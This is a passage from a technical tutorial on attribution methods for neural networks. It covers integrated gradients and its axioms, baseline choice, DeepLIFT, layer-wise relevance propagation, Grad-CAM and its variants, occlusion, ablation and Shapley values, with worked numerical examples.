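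The first step uses a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply directly to networks, because a network's output can fall as well as rise. Their counterexample uses a path that doubles back. For instance, suppose F = x1 × x2, the input is (0.5, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. The path raises x1 to 1, then raises x2 to 1, and then lowers x1 to 0.5. Along this path x1 scores −0.5 and x2 scores 1. These add up to the correct total of 0.5, but x1's score is negative even though raising x1 can never lower this output. An extra axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, excludes such paths. It requires that no score be negative if no move from the baseline towards the input lowers the output. The remaining methods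 follow a path that does not double back, or average over several such paths.

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) disproves the second step. The symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method can take the straight line in those cases and a curved path otherwise without breaking the axiom. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repair the argument by also requiring that scores stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use one path without doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this requirement and the symmetry axiom.

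The restriction to one path matters because methods that average over several paths include Shapley values, a method from game theory covered in a later section. Shapley values can differ greatly from integrated gradients. Suppose the output is the smaller of x1 and x2, with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to x1, while Shapley values give each feature 0.5. For x1¹⁰⁰ × x2, with both features raised from 0 to 2, integrated gradients gives x1 100/101 of the total and Shapley values give it half.

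Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that other sets of axioms single out integrated gradients without assuming a single path. One set includes proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features. They concede that this requirement looks more sensible for investors sharing a return than for a network's inputs, and they doubt that there is a single best method. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The uniqueness proofs are sound, but they justify choosing integrated gradients only for someone who already accepts the axiom that rules out the other methods.

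### Choosing a baseline

These axioms don't determine which baseline to use, and the choice can change a map completely. Any feature that equals its baseline value scores zero because of the factor (x_i − x′_i). On the three-input network, moving the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0.8665) changes the scores from (0, −0.222, −5.199) to (0, −0.222, 0). The input, the network and the gradient along the line are the same in both cases, but x3 now equals its baseline value.

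With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always score zero, even when the object itself is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a map for "killer whale" that leaves the black parts of the whale unmarked. In the article's medical example, the baseline for blood sugar is zero, which is a fatal level. If a patient had that reading, integrated gradients would attribute none of the predicted danger to it.

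*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", and a map made with that baseline would partly explain the alteration. For photographs, the paper recommends black over noise because black may show edges more cleanly. If a network takes values centred on zero, as Simonyan's did, a baseline of zeros is an average colour, so users need to check that their baseline really is black.

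*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternative baselines. Suppose a black object, with pixel values of 0, is on a pale background with values of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the factor (x_i − x′_i) for pixels inside each area and on either side of the boundary. Blurring here replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its two neighbours in the row.

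| Baseline | Inside object | Object's edge | Background's edge | Inside background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| White | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Blurred copy | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Farthest possible image | −1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Uniform noise | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 0.9 |

A blurred copy of the image seems a sensible baseline for missing information because a person can no longer make out the object. However, integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is zero wherever a pixel matches its surroundings. The map therefore emphasises edges and fine texture whether or not the network relies on them. Another baseline sets each pixel to black or white, whichever is farther from its original value. The difference is then never zero, but the object is still visible with its brightness reversed, so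 this baseline does not represent missing information.

A baseline of uniform noise isn't biased towards any colour, but in any one draw some pixels land close to their own value in the photograph and score almost nothing. Averaging the scores over many draws removes these accidental gaps. The baseline can also be noise centred on the photograph, but the scores then add up only to the difference between the photograph's output and the average output for its noisy copies. That difference may be close to zero if the network still recognises the copies.

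Averaging also works with fixed colours. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the maps for a black and a white baseline. No pixel can match both baselines, so none automatically gets zero attribution, although the choice of black and white is arbitrary.

### Expected gradients

If the baseline is to be an average, real examples are the obvious thing to average over. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed *expected gradients*, which uses the training data as the source of baselines:

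EG_i = average of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

For each term, the program picks a random training example as x′ and a random α between 0 and 1. It evaluates one point on each of many lines instead of placing all the points on a single line. Each point requires one backward pass.

Completeness then means that the scores add up to the output minus the mean output over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out for random baselines in general. The map therefore shows why the input differs from a typical one. On the three-input network, giving equal weight to the baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8665) produces scores of (0, −0.22, −2.60). Their sum, −2.82, equals the output of −4.42 minus the mean baseline output of −1.60.

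A few draws give only a rough estimate. With four draws and baselines very near zero, Captum's GradientShap, a similar method that also adds noise to the input, returns (−0.392, −0.284, −4.685) on the same network. The exact scores for a zero baseline are (0, −0.222, −5.199). The −0.392 for x1 is about what one would get if the noise switched h2 off in one of the four draws.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17, mostly by about 2 per cent. The researchers calculated the odds of this happening by chance as below 1 in 10,000, but their test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the measures as separate trials, although they are variations on one procedure. They were mainly interested in training, where they penalised networks for speckled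 attributions and found that one draw per training step was enough. On small photographs, this made a network more robust to noise but cut its accuracy from 93 to 85 per cent.

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients often gives too much weight to irrelevant background. A plain lawn differs from what other photographs show in the same place, so the difference that multiplies each lawn pixel's gradient is not zero, and any gradient along the lines from those photographs to the input adds to the pixel's score.

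### The path between baseline and input

The points on the line are also a problem. A photograph at 5 per cent of its brightness is nearly black and may be unlike anything in the network's training data, yet much of the attribution can come from such images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots an image classifier's output along the line. The score for the correct class rises steeply at small values of α and then flattens, so the large gradients come from the dimmest copies.

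Attributions along every path from the same baseline have the same total, so completeness doesn't show which path is better. For F = x1 × x2 at (1, 1), the straight line from zero gives each feature 0.5, while a path that raises x1 before x2 gives x1 0 and x2 1.

One alternative starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually removes the blur, so the intermediate images look like out-of-focus photographs. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses the path step by step, bringing in the least important features first. In its example of a flower pot, this leaves less noise outside the pot. Such a path depends on the network, and the paper claims completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance for the method, but not linearity. *IG2* (2024) also builds its path step by step, changing each feature in proportion to a normalised gradient, and also satisfies completeness.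 The main attraction of these methods is cleaner maps but, as with SmoothGrad, a clean map may mean that the method has removed either noise or something the network responds to.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens. DeepLIFT, proposed in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), runs the network on both the baseline and the input, records how much each unit's value changes, and sends those changes backwards in place of gradients.

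For each connection, DeepLIFT computes a *multiplier*, the contribution to the output's change divided by the input's change. Multipliers combine from layer to layer like gradients, by multiplication along each path and addition across paths. In a weighted sum the multiplier is simply the weight. For a ReLU, the *rescale rule* sets it to

multiplier = (change in the value after the ReLU) / (change in the value before it)

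In the saturated example, x moves from 0 to 2, so 1 − x moves from 1 to −1, a change of −2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so its multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5, whereas its gradient at x = 2 is zero. The multipliers before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the score for x is 2 × (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 1, the same as with integrated gradients.

The two methods also agree on the three-input network, where Captum prints the same scores for both. With a zero baseline, every value before a ReLU starts at 0. The unit h1 moves to −4.709 but its output stays at 0, so its multiplier is 0. For h2 and h3, the values before and after the ReLU change by the same amount, so the multiplier is 1. These multipliers equal the gradients of the three units, which are the same all along the line from the baseline to the input that integrated gradients uses. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with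 the Package innsight* (2023) reports more generally that the rescale rule with a zero baseline coincides with gradient times input when the activation functions pass through zero. The match also depends on the hidden layer having no constants.

With such constants, DeepLIFT can break implementation invariance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* demonstrates this with two equivalent networks at the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zeros. A simplified pair shows why:

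- first network = ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2)
- second network = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2)

The two outputs are equal whenever x2 is not negative. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, because the extra ReLU changes the ratio for x1 alone. Each pair of scores adds up to 1, so checking completeness would not reveal the difference.

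The rescale rule can also give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. A network can compute the smaller of x1 and x2 as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (3, 1), x1 contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, so it scores zero and x2 gets credit for the entire output of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, since the output depends on both inputs. Their second rule, *RevealCancel*, treats the positive and negative inputs to a ReLU separately and averages the effect of each with and without the other. It gives both features 0.5, matching their Shapley values. Captum offers only the rescale rule.

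The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for integrated gradients. For networks that read DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results by using several shuffled copies of each sequence as baselines and averaging the scores. Shuffling keeps the count of each letter but changes the order, so the scores reflect what the order contributed.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, uses no explicit baseline. It treats the target output as a quantity called relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that fed it. The *conservation rule* requires every layer to hold the same total relevance. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that DeepLIFT follows a similar rule, in which the total is the output's change from its baseline value.

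The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to each unit's contribution. The *epsilon rule* adds a small number ε to the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j [a_i × w_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j))] × R_j

Here a_i is the value of unit i, w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j, z_j is the weighted sum that unit j computes, and R_j is unit j's relevance.

With ε = 0, LRP divides the three-input network's output of −4.421 into −0.356 for h2, −5.065 for h3 and +1 for the constant in the output. The value of h2 is 0.178, the sum of −0.689 from x1 and 0.867 from x3, so its share divides into 1.377 for x1 and −1.733 for x3. The share for h3 divides into −1.377 for x1, −0.222 for x2 and −3.466 for x3. The totals for the three inputs are again (0, −0.222, −5.199). Shrikumar and colleagues note that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient times input,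 up to a scaling factor. A feature with a value of zero therefore scores zero, as it would with a zero baseline.

The adjustment matters when contributions nearly cancel. LRP splits h2's relevance of −0.356 into shares of opposite sign that are almost four and five times as large, and such shares grow as z_j approaches zero. Setting ε to 0.1 at the hidden units reduces these shares and changes the scores to (−0.47, −0.22, −4.51). The scores now add up to −5.20 instead of −5.42 because ε absorbs the rest. It also reduces the relevance passing through h2 more than that passing through h3, so x1's two effects no longer cancel.

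Other LRP rules pass relevance only along positive contributions, which gives cleaner maps. In a deep network, this can remove the later layers' influence on the map. Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second, while the second passes 0.4 and 0.6. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the layers below hold (0.7, 0.3) and then (0.61, 0.39). If it all starts at the second, they hold (0.4, 0.6) and then (0.52, 0.48). Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, so after five layers the two maps differ by only about 0.002, and the map at the input looks almost the same whatever the later layers computed, apart from its overall strength.

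The same argument applies to other backward rules that multiply by non-negative numbers at every layer, though how quickly the maps converge depends on the weights. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, which also discards negative signals, gives maps that change far less with the chosen class than gradient maps do. The gradient, the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT's rescale rule keep negative weights, so differences in the later layers can still affect the map.

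LRP and DeepLIFT need further rules for transformers, the networks behind current language models. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe both methods as backward passes with customised steps for particular functions. Transformers contain functions for which the usual steps fail. Their attention layers multiply a weight, which sets how much one word draws on another, by a value, which carries the information, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2, but gradient times input credits 2 to each, for a total of 4. AttnLRP, a version of LRP from 2024, restores the total to 2 by halving the credit each factor receives.

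Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem. They divide their inputs by a measure of their spread, so doubling the inputs leaves the outputs practically unchanged, and the products of gradient and input add up to about zero. Treating the divisor as a constant lets relevance pass back through the layer. For the softmax inside attention, AttnLRP uses a local linear approximation, which does not conserve relevance exactly. The equal split in attention is also a convention. Treating the attention weight as fixed would conserve the total just as well, but would send all the relevance to the value and none to the words that determined the weight.

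## Grad-CAM: heatmaps from a network's late layers

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all carry scores back through every layer to the pixels. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops at a late layer of a convolutional network and builds the heatmap from the coarse grids of numbers there. The heatmap is a soft blob instead of a speckled image, and it changes clearly with the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and the map for "boxer" covers only the dog.

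### Feature maps and class activation mapping

A filter in a convolutional network produces one number for each position it visits, and the number is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. These numbers form a grid called a *feature map*. (The "features" here are visual patterns, not the input units that receive scores.) Each layer has many filters, so it produces many maps, and the next layer's filters slide over the whole stack. Pooling steps shrink the maps. By its last convolutional layer, VGG-16 has turned a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells.

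Maps this late in the network respond to complex things such as parts of objects, but still record where those things are. Many networks then lose the positions in *fully connected* layers, where every output is a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer.

The predecessor of Grad-CAM, class activation mapping or CAM, needs a network without such a mixture. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each feature map to a single number and then compute each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so

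class score = Σ_k w_k × (average of map k) = average over cells of (Σ_k w_k × A_k)

where A_k is feature map k and w_k is its weight for the class. The bracket on the right holds one number per cell, and these numbers are the class activation map.

Few classifiers of the time ended this way, so Zhou's team had to replace the last layers and retrain, which usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. But the maps located objects better, with an error of 42.9 per cent compared with 46.4 per cent for Simonyan's gradient maps.

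### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM replaces the trained weights of CAM with averaged gradients, so it works on a convolutional network without retraining. The steps are:

1. Run the network, choose a class score y, and run the backward pass as far as the chosen layer. This gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get its weight, α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k.
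3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results.
4. Apply ReLU to the sum.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 3], [1, 0]], with weights of 1 and −0.5. The weighted sum is [[1, −1.5], [−0.5, 2]], and after ReLU the heatmap is [[1, 0], [0, 2]]. ReLU removes the second map's evidence against the class, so the top-right cell, where that evidence was strongest, looks the same as a cell that had no effect.

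Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only the regions that support the class, because negative values probably belong to other objects. Without it, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. But a reader who wants to know why a score was not higher needs the negative values. To show them, Selvaraju and colleagues also drew maps with the signs of the gradients reversed. In the example, the reversed map is [[0, 1.5], [0.5, 0]], which marks the regions whose removal should raise the score.

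In a network of the type Zhou's team used, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so Grad-CAM and CAM give the same heatmap. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM did on a retrained version of the network. Grad-CAM's location error was 56.51 per cent with one guess per image and 46.41 per cent with five, compared with 57.20 and 45.14 per cent for CAM. The retrained network was worse at naming the objects, with an error of 33.40 per cent instead of 30.38.

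Grad-CAM can also explain outputs other than class scores. In one example, a network answers a question about the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" covers the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covers its yellow cap.

Grad-CAM can produce a clear map even for a class that the network considers very improbable. Selvaraju's team altered the cat-and-dog photograph so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The team considered this a sign of robustness. Software usually scales each map to its own maximum, so a reader also needs to see the class's score beside the map.

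### Resolution and reach

A 14-by-14 map on a 224-pixel image has cells 16 pixels wide. The heatmap's smooth outline comes from interpolation between the 196 values, so it can't show which side of a narrow edge mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected this was why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) reports the same limit in a small network that recognises 38 hand signs. When the network mistook one sign for another with a similar fist and thumb, the maps for the right and wrong answers both fell on the fist, and the difference between the signs was smaller than a cell.

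A finer grid helps with locating objects. Zhou and colleagues removed several layers from GoogLeNet, another image classifier, which increased its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The error in locating objects fell from 49.34 to 43.00 per cent, although the network became slightly worse at classification. They attribute the improvement to the finer grid, but they had also added a new layer and retrained the network.

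The squares are also misleading because a cell's value can depend on pixels far outside the square it covers. A 3-by-3 filter uses one neighbour on each side, so after two such layers a value depends on a patch 5 pixels wide. Each pooling step doubles the distance, in pixels, that later filters reach. After VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers and the four pooling steps between them, the patch is 196 pixels wide. Strong colour on a beagle therefore means that the network detected something useful at that position, but that detection may have depended on the lawn around the dog.

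In some networks, every cell of a feature map depends on the whole image. Ahmed and Syfullah's network, for example, multiplies each feature map by a number computed from all the positions in the stack of maps. The maps still show where a pattern was strong, but not which pixels made it strong.

### Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but the choice affects the heatmap. Selvaraju's team tried several layers of VGG-16 and the older AlexNet and found that the earlier the layer, the worse the map located the object. Early filters cover small patches of the image and respond to local patterns that are useful mainly as input to the next layer. The last convolutional layer is therefore the usual choice.

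Ahmed and Syfullah drew maps after each of the sign-language network's four stages. The first map highlighted every edge in the photograph, and the second began to separate the hand from the background. The third had sharp peaks on individual fingers, which merged in the fourth into a single region over the fingers and palm. The last two stages have the same 14-by-14 grid, so resolution does not explain the difference between their maps.

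If we judge layers by how well their maps fit the object, we assume that the network used the object. If it relied on a texture in the background instead, an earlier layer might show this better, even though its map would fit the object less well.

### Guided Grad-CAM

To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM map and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by a guided-backpropagation map. In the result, called *guided Grad-CAM*, the Grad-CAM map shows the region and the guided-backpropagation map adds detail within it, such as a tiger cat's stripes. In a test, 43 crowdworkers correctly identified the class that a picture was meant to explain in 61.23 per cent of cases with guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone.

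The team also masked patches of the photograph and compared the resulting changes in score with the maps. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.261 for guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. All three are low, and the detail that guided backpropagation adds to Grad-CAM made almost no difference. This is unsurprising, because Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation largely redraws the image whichever class the user chooses. The stripes in a guided Grad-CAM picture are therefore poor evidence that the network used stripes.

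### Grad-CAM++

Averaging the gradients over the whole grid also makes small regions faint. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, which detect parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest part therefore gets less than a seventh of the colour strength of the largest, although each of its cells matters just as much.

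Their method, Grad-CAM++, drops negative gradients, multiplies each remaining gradient g by a factor, and adds the results. In its standard form, the factor simplifies to 1/(2 + g × S), where S is the sum of the values in the feature map. If the detected cells have a value of 1, the three weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, apart from a shared multiplier. The smallest part now has more than half the strength of the largest.

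*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) criticises the derivation of this factor and finds that the method gives very nearly the same result as Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero. This can happen, for example, when g × S is much smaller than 2, because the formula then gives a factor of about ½ for every gradient, which makes no difference to the picture after scaling.

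Dropping the negative gradients discards evidence against the class. Suppose a cell holds 2 in a map with a weight of 1 and 3 in a map with a weight of −0.5. Grad-CAM gives that cell a value of 0.5. If all the gradients in the second map are negative, a method that drops them gives the cell a value of 2.

Measurements comparing Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ conflict. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its map, so only the highlighted parts remained visible, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the average drop was 36.84 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56 per cent for Grad-CAM. Ahmed and Syfullah used the same measure on 200 images of hand signs and found the opposite, with drops of 97.40 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 53.71 per cent for Grad-CAM.

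Maps that hide little of the photograph tend to score better on average drop. A map at full strength everywhere would leave the photograph unchanged and get a perfect score of zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ maps covered more of the object than Grad-CAM maps, but on the hand signs the Grad-CAM++ maps were more compact and confined to the fingers. The broader maps scored better in both studies, so average drop can't show which method is more faithful.

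Ahmed and Syfullah also report deletion and insertion scores, which are computed by removing or restoring pixels in order of attribution and so depend less on how much of the image the map covers. Grad-CAM did better on both. It scored 0.081 against 0.110 for deletion (lower is better) and 0.888 against 0.774 for insertion (higher is better). A random order gave 0.211 for deletion and 0.605 for insertion. This is fair evidence for preferring Grad-CAM on their network, but it doesn't establish that sharper maps are generally less faithful.

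### What averaging the gradients can hide

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, which gives each feature map a single weight everywhere even though the map may matter in one place and not in another. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the maps. This applies gradient times input to the feature maps instead of the pixels.

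The two feature maps from the earlier example show the difference. Suppose the first map's gradient is 4 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 1. Suppose the second map's gradient is −0.5 everywhere.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Its gradient | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second map | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Its gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
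| Grad-CAM before ReLU | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| HiResCAM before ReLU | 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Grad-CAM colours the bottom-right cell most strongly because the first map holds a 2 there, even though a small change to that 2 would not change the score. HiResCAM assigns that cell a value of zero.

If the network has a single fully connected layer after these maps, the gradients are that layer's weights, and HiResCAM shows exactly what each cell added to the score. Its four values sum to 2, the class score minus the layer's constant, while Grad-CAM's sum to 1.

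Draelos and Carin tested both methods on modified versions of two classifiers, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM's maps fitted the marked outlines of objects slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8 per cent against 29.1 on ResNet-34 and 29.4 against 28.9 on DenseNet-121. Crowdworkers also judged Grad-CAM's maps larger and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin therefore accept that Grad-CAM may be more useful for outlining objects, but they reject overlap as a test of an explanation, because if a network recognises boats by the water, a correct map should highlight the water.

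Draelos and Carin's argument is sound, but it applies to fewer networks than their paper's title suggests. Standard ResNets and DenseNets average their feature maps before the final layer, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps for these networks. Draelos and Carin had to remove the averaging to make the methods differ. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, so neither method comes with a guarantee for it. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to cells of the last grid, and each cell may depend on a large part of the photograph.

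### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM also works on vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps in their late layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then update each token using information from the others. Grad-CAM software arranges the tokens in their original grid and treats the values at each position in their lists as one feature map. For a 224-pixel image, the grid is 14 by 14 in ViT-B/16, a widely used model with patches 16 pixels wide, and 7 by 7 in ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide.

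In a vision transformer, a late token can contain information from anywhere in the image, so its position in the grid is a weaker guide to which pixels mattered than it is in a convolutional network. Many vision transformers also compute the class score from an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. In these models, the patch tokens no longer affect the score after the last attention layer, so their gradients there are zero and the user has to choose an earlier layer.

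Other methods use the attention layers directly. LeGrad, for example, takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention scores. TIS removes subsets of tokens and records how the output changes. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) compares Grad-CAM with these and other methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and introduces AHA, which trains a separate network to draw the maps. The table gives some results for ViT-B/16's predicted class, averaged over black, grey and blurred baselines.

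| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |

Grad-CAM came last of the methods tested on both measures. It was also last on ViT-B/32, although its deletion score there improved to 0.234. LeGrad was better and faster, so there is little reason to choose Grad-CAM for these two models. TIS had the best insertion score in the table but took about 80 times as long as Grad-CAM.

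AHA's own results call for more caution, because Schinagl and colleagues trained it to do well on deletion and insertion. It also needs retraining for each classifier it explains. Its maps follow the outlines of objects much more closely than a grid of patches can. But the training averaged the scores over regions 8 to 32 pixels wide, so the finer outlines may come more from the network that draws the map, which builds on a separate pretrained vision model, than from the classifier.

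## Removing and replacing inputs: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Gradient methods and Grad-CAM need access to the inside of a network, but another family of methods needs only its outputs. These methods remove part of the input, run the model again and record how the target output changes, so they also work on models that have no gradients or that a company offers only through a web service. Most networks can't accept a missing input, so removing a feature means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can affect the output too.

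### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus used *occlusion* to test whether their classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image, ran the network at each position, and mapped the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. The part of an image that produces the strongest response inside a network may therefore not be the part that most affects its output.

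Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability that remained after covering each region, so blue, the low end of their scale, marks the regions that mattered most. Other software plots the drop in probability, which reverses the colours.

Patch size and stride, the distance the patch moves each time, both shape the map. Suppose an image is a row of six pixels and the score is simply the value of the third, which is 1. The patch sets pixels to 0, and Captum gives each pixel the average fall over all the patches that covered it:

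| Patch width | Stride | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the wider patch, pixels 1 and 2 get full scores only because every patch that covers them also covers pixel 3. The stride can also cause uneven coverage. The documentation for *SlidingWindow*, from another library called xaitk-saliency, warns that this happens when the stride doesn't divide the patch width evenly. Its default stride of 20 pixels doesn't evenly divide its default patch width of 50 pixels.

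Small patches are more precise but miss redundant evidence. In the earlier example, where a beagle's ears or muzzle alone would give the full score, covering either one changes nothing, so both stay blank on the heatmap. A patch large enough to cover both lowers the score. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness, which is a judgement about how the heatmap looks.

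The fill colour matters, as the baseline does in integrated gradients, because a black patch on a black dog removes nothing. Captum fills with zeros by default. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), some researchers replaced the grey square with random pixel values, which avoids favouring one colour but adds a texture that few photographs contain.

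### Ablation

*Ablation* applies the same idea to any feature, one at a time:

score of feature i = F(x) − F(x with feature i set to its baseline value)

The table lists the three-input network's first output for every combination of features. Features not listed in a column are set to their baseline value of zero.

| Present | none | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1, x2 | x1, x3 | x2, x3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
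| Output | 1 | −0.377 | 0.778 | −4.199 | −0.599 | −4.199 | −4.421 | −4.421 |

Removing x1 from the full input leaves the output at −4.421, so x1 scores 0. Removing x2 changes the output to −4.199, so x2 scores −4.421 + 4.199 = −0.222. Removing x3 changes it to −0.599, so x3 scores −4.421 + 0.599 = −3.822. The three scores add up to −4.044, but the output changes by −5.421 from the baseline to the input. Ablation doesn't satisfy completeness because it tests each feature only with all the others in place.

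### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, they start from the baseline, add the features one at a time, and record how much the output changes with each. They then average over every possible order:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features without i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With three features, this probability is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both of the other features.

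For x1, the table gives four differences:

- added to nothing: −0.377 − 1 = −1.377
- added to x2: −0.599 − 0.778 = −1.377
- added to x3: −4.199 + 4.199 = 0
- added to x2 and x3: −4.421 + 4.421 = 0

Its Shapley value is (1/3 + 1/6) × (−1.377) = −0.689. The same calculation gives −0.222 for x2 and −4.510 for x3, and the three values sum to −5.421, the full change.

The feature x1 scores zero under ablation because x3 is present when x1 is removed. When x3 is zero, the hidden unit h2 is off, so x1 acts only through h3 and lowers the output by 1.377. When x3 is present, h2 is on, and x1 also raises the output by 1.377 by reducing h2, so the two effects cancel. Shapley values average the two cases, since x1 is added before x3 in half of the orders.

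### Four ways to divide one interaction

Added alone to the baseline, the features change the output by −1.377, −0.222 and −5.199. These changes add up to −6.798, which is 1.377 too low. The missing +1.377 appears only when x1 and x3 are both present, and the methods differ only in who gets it:

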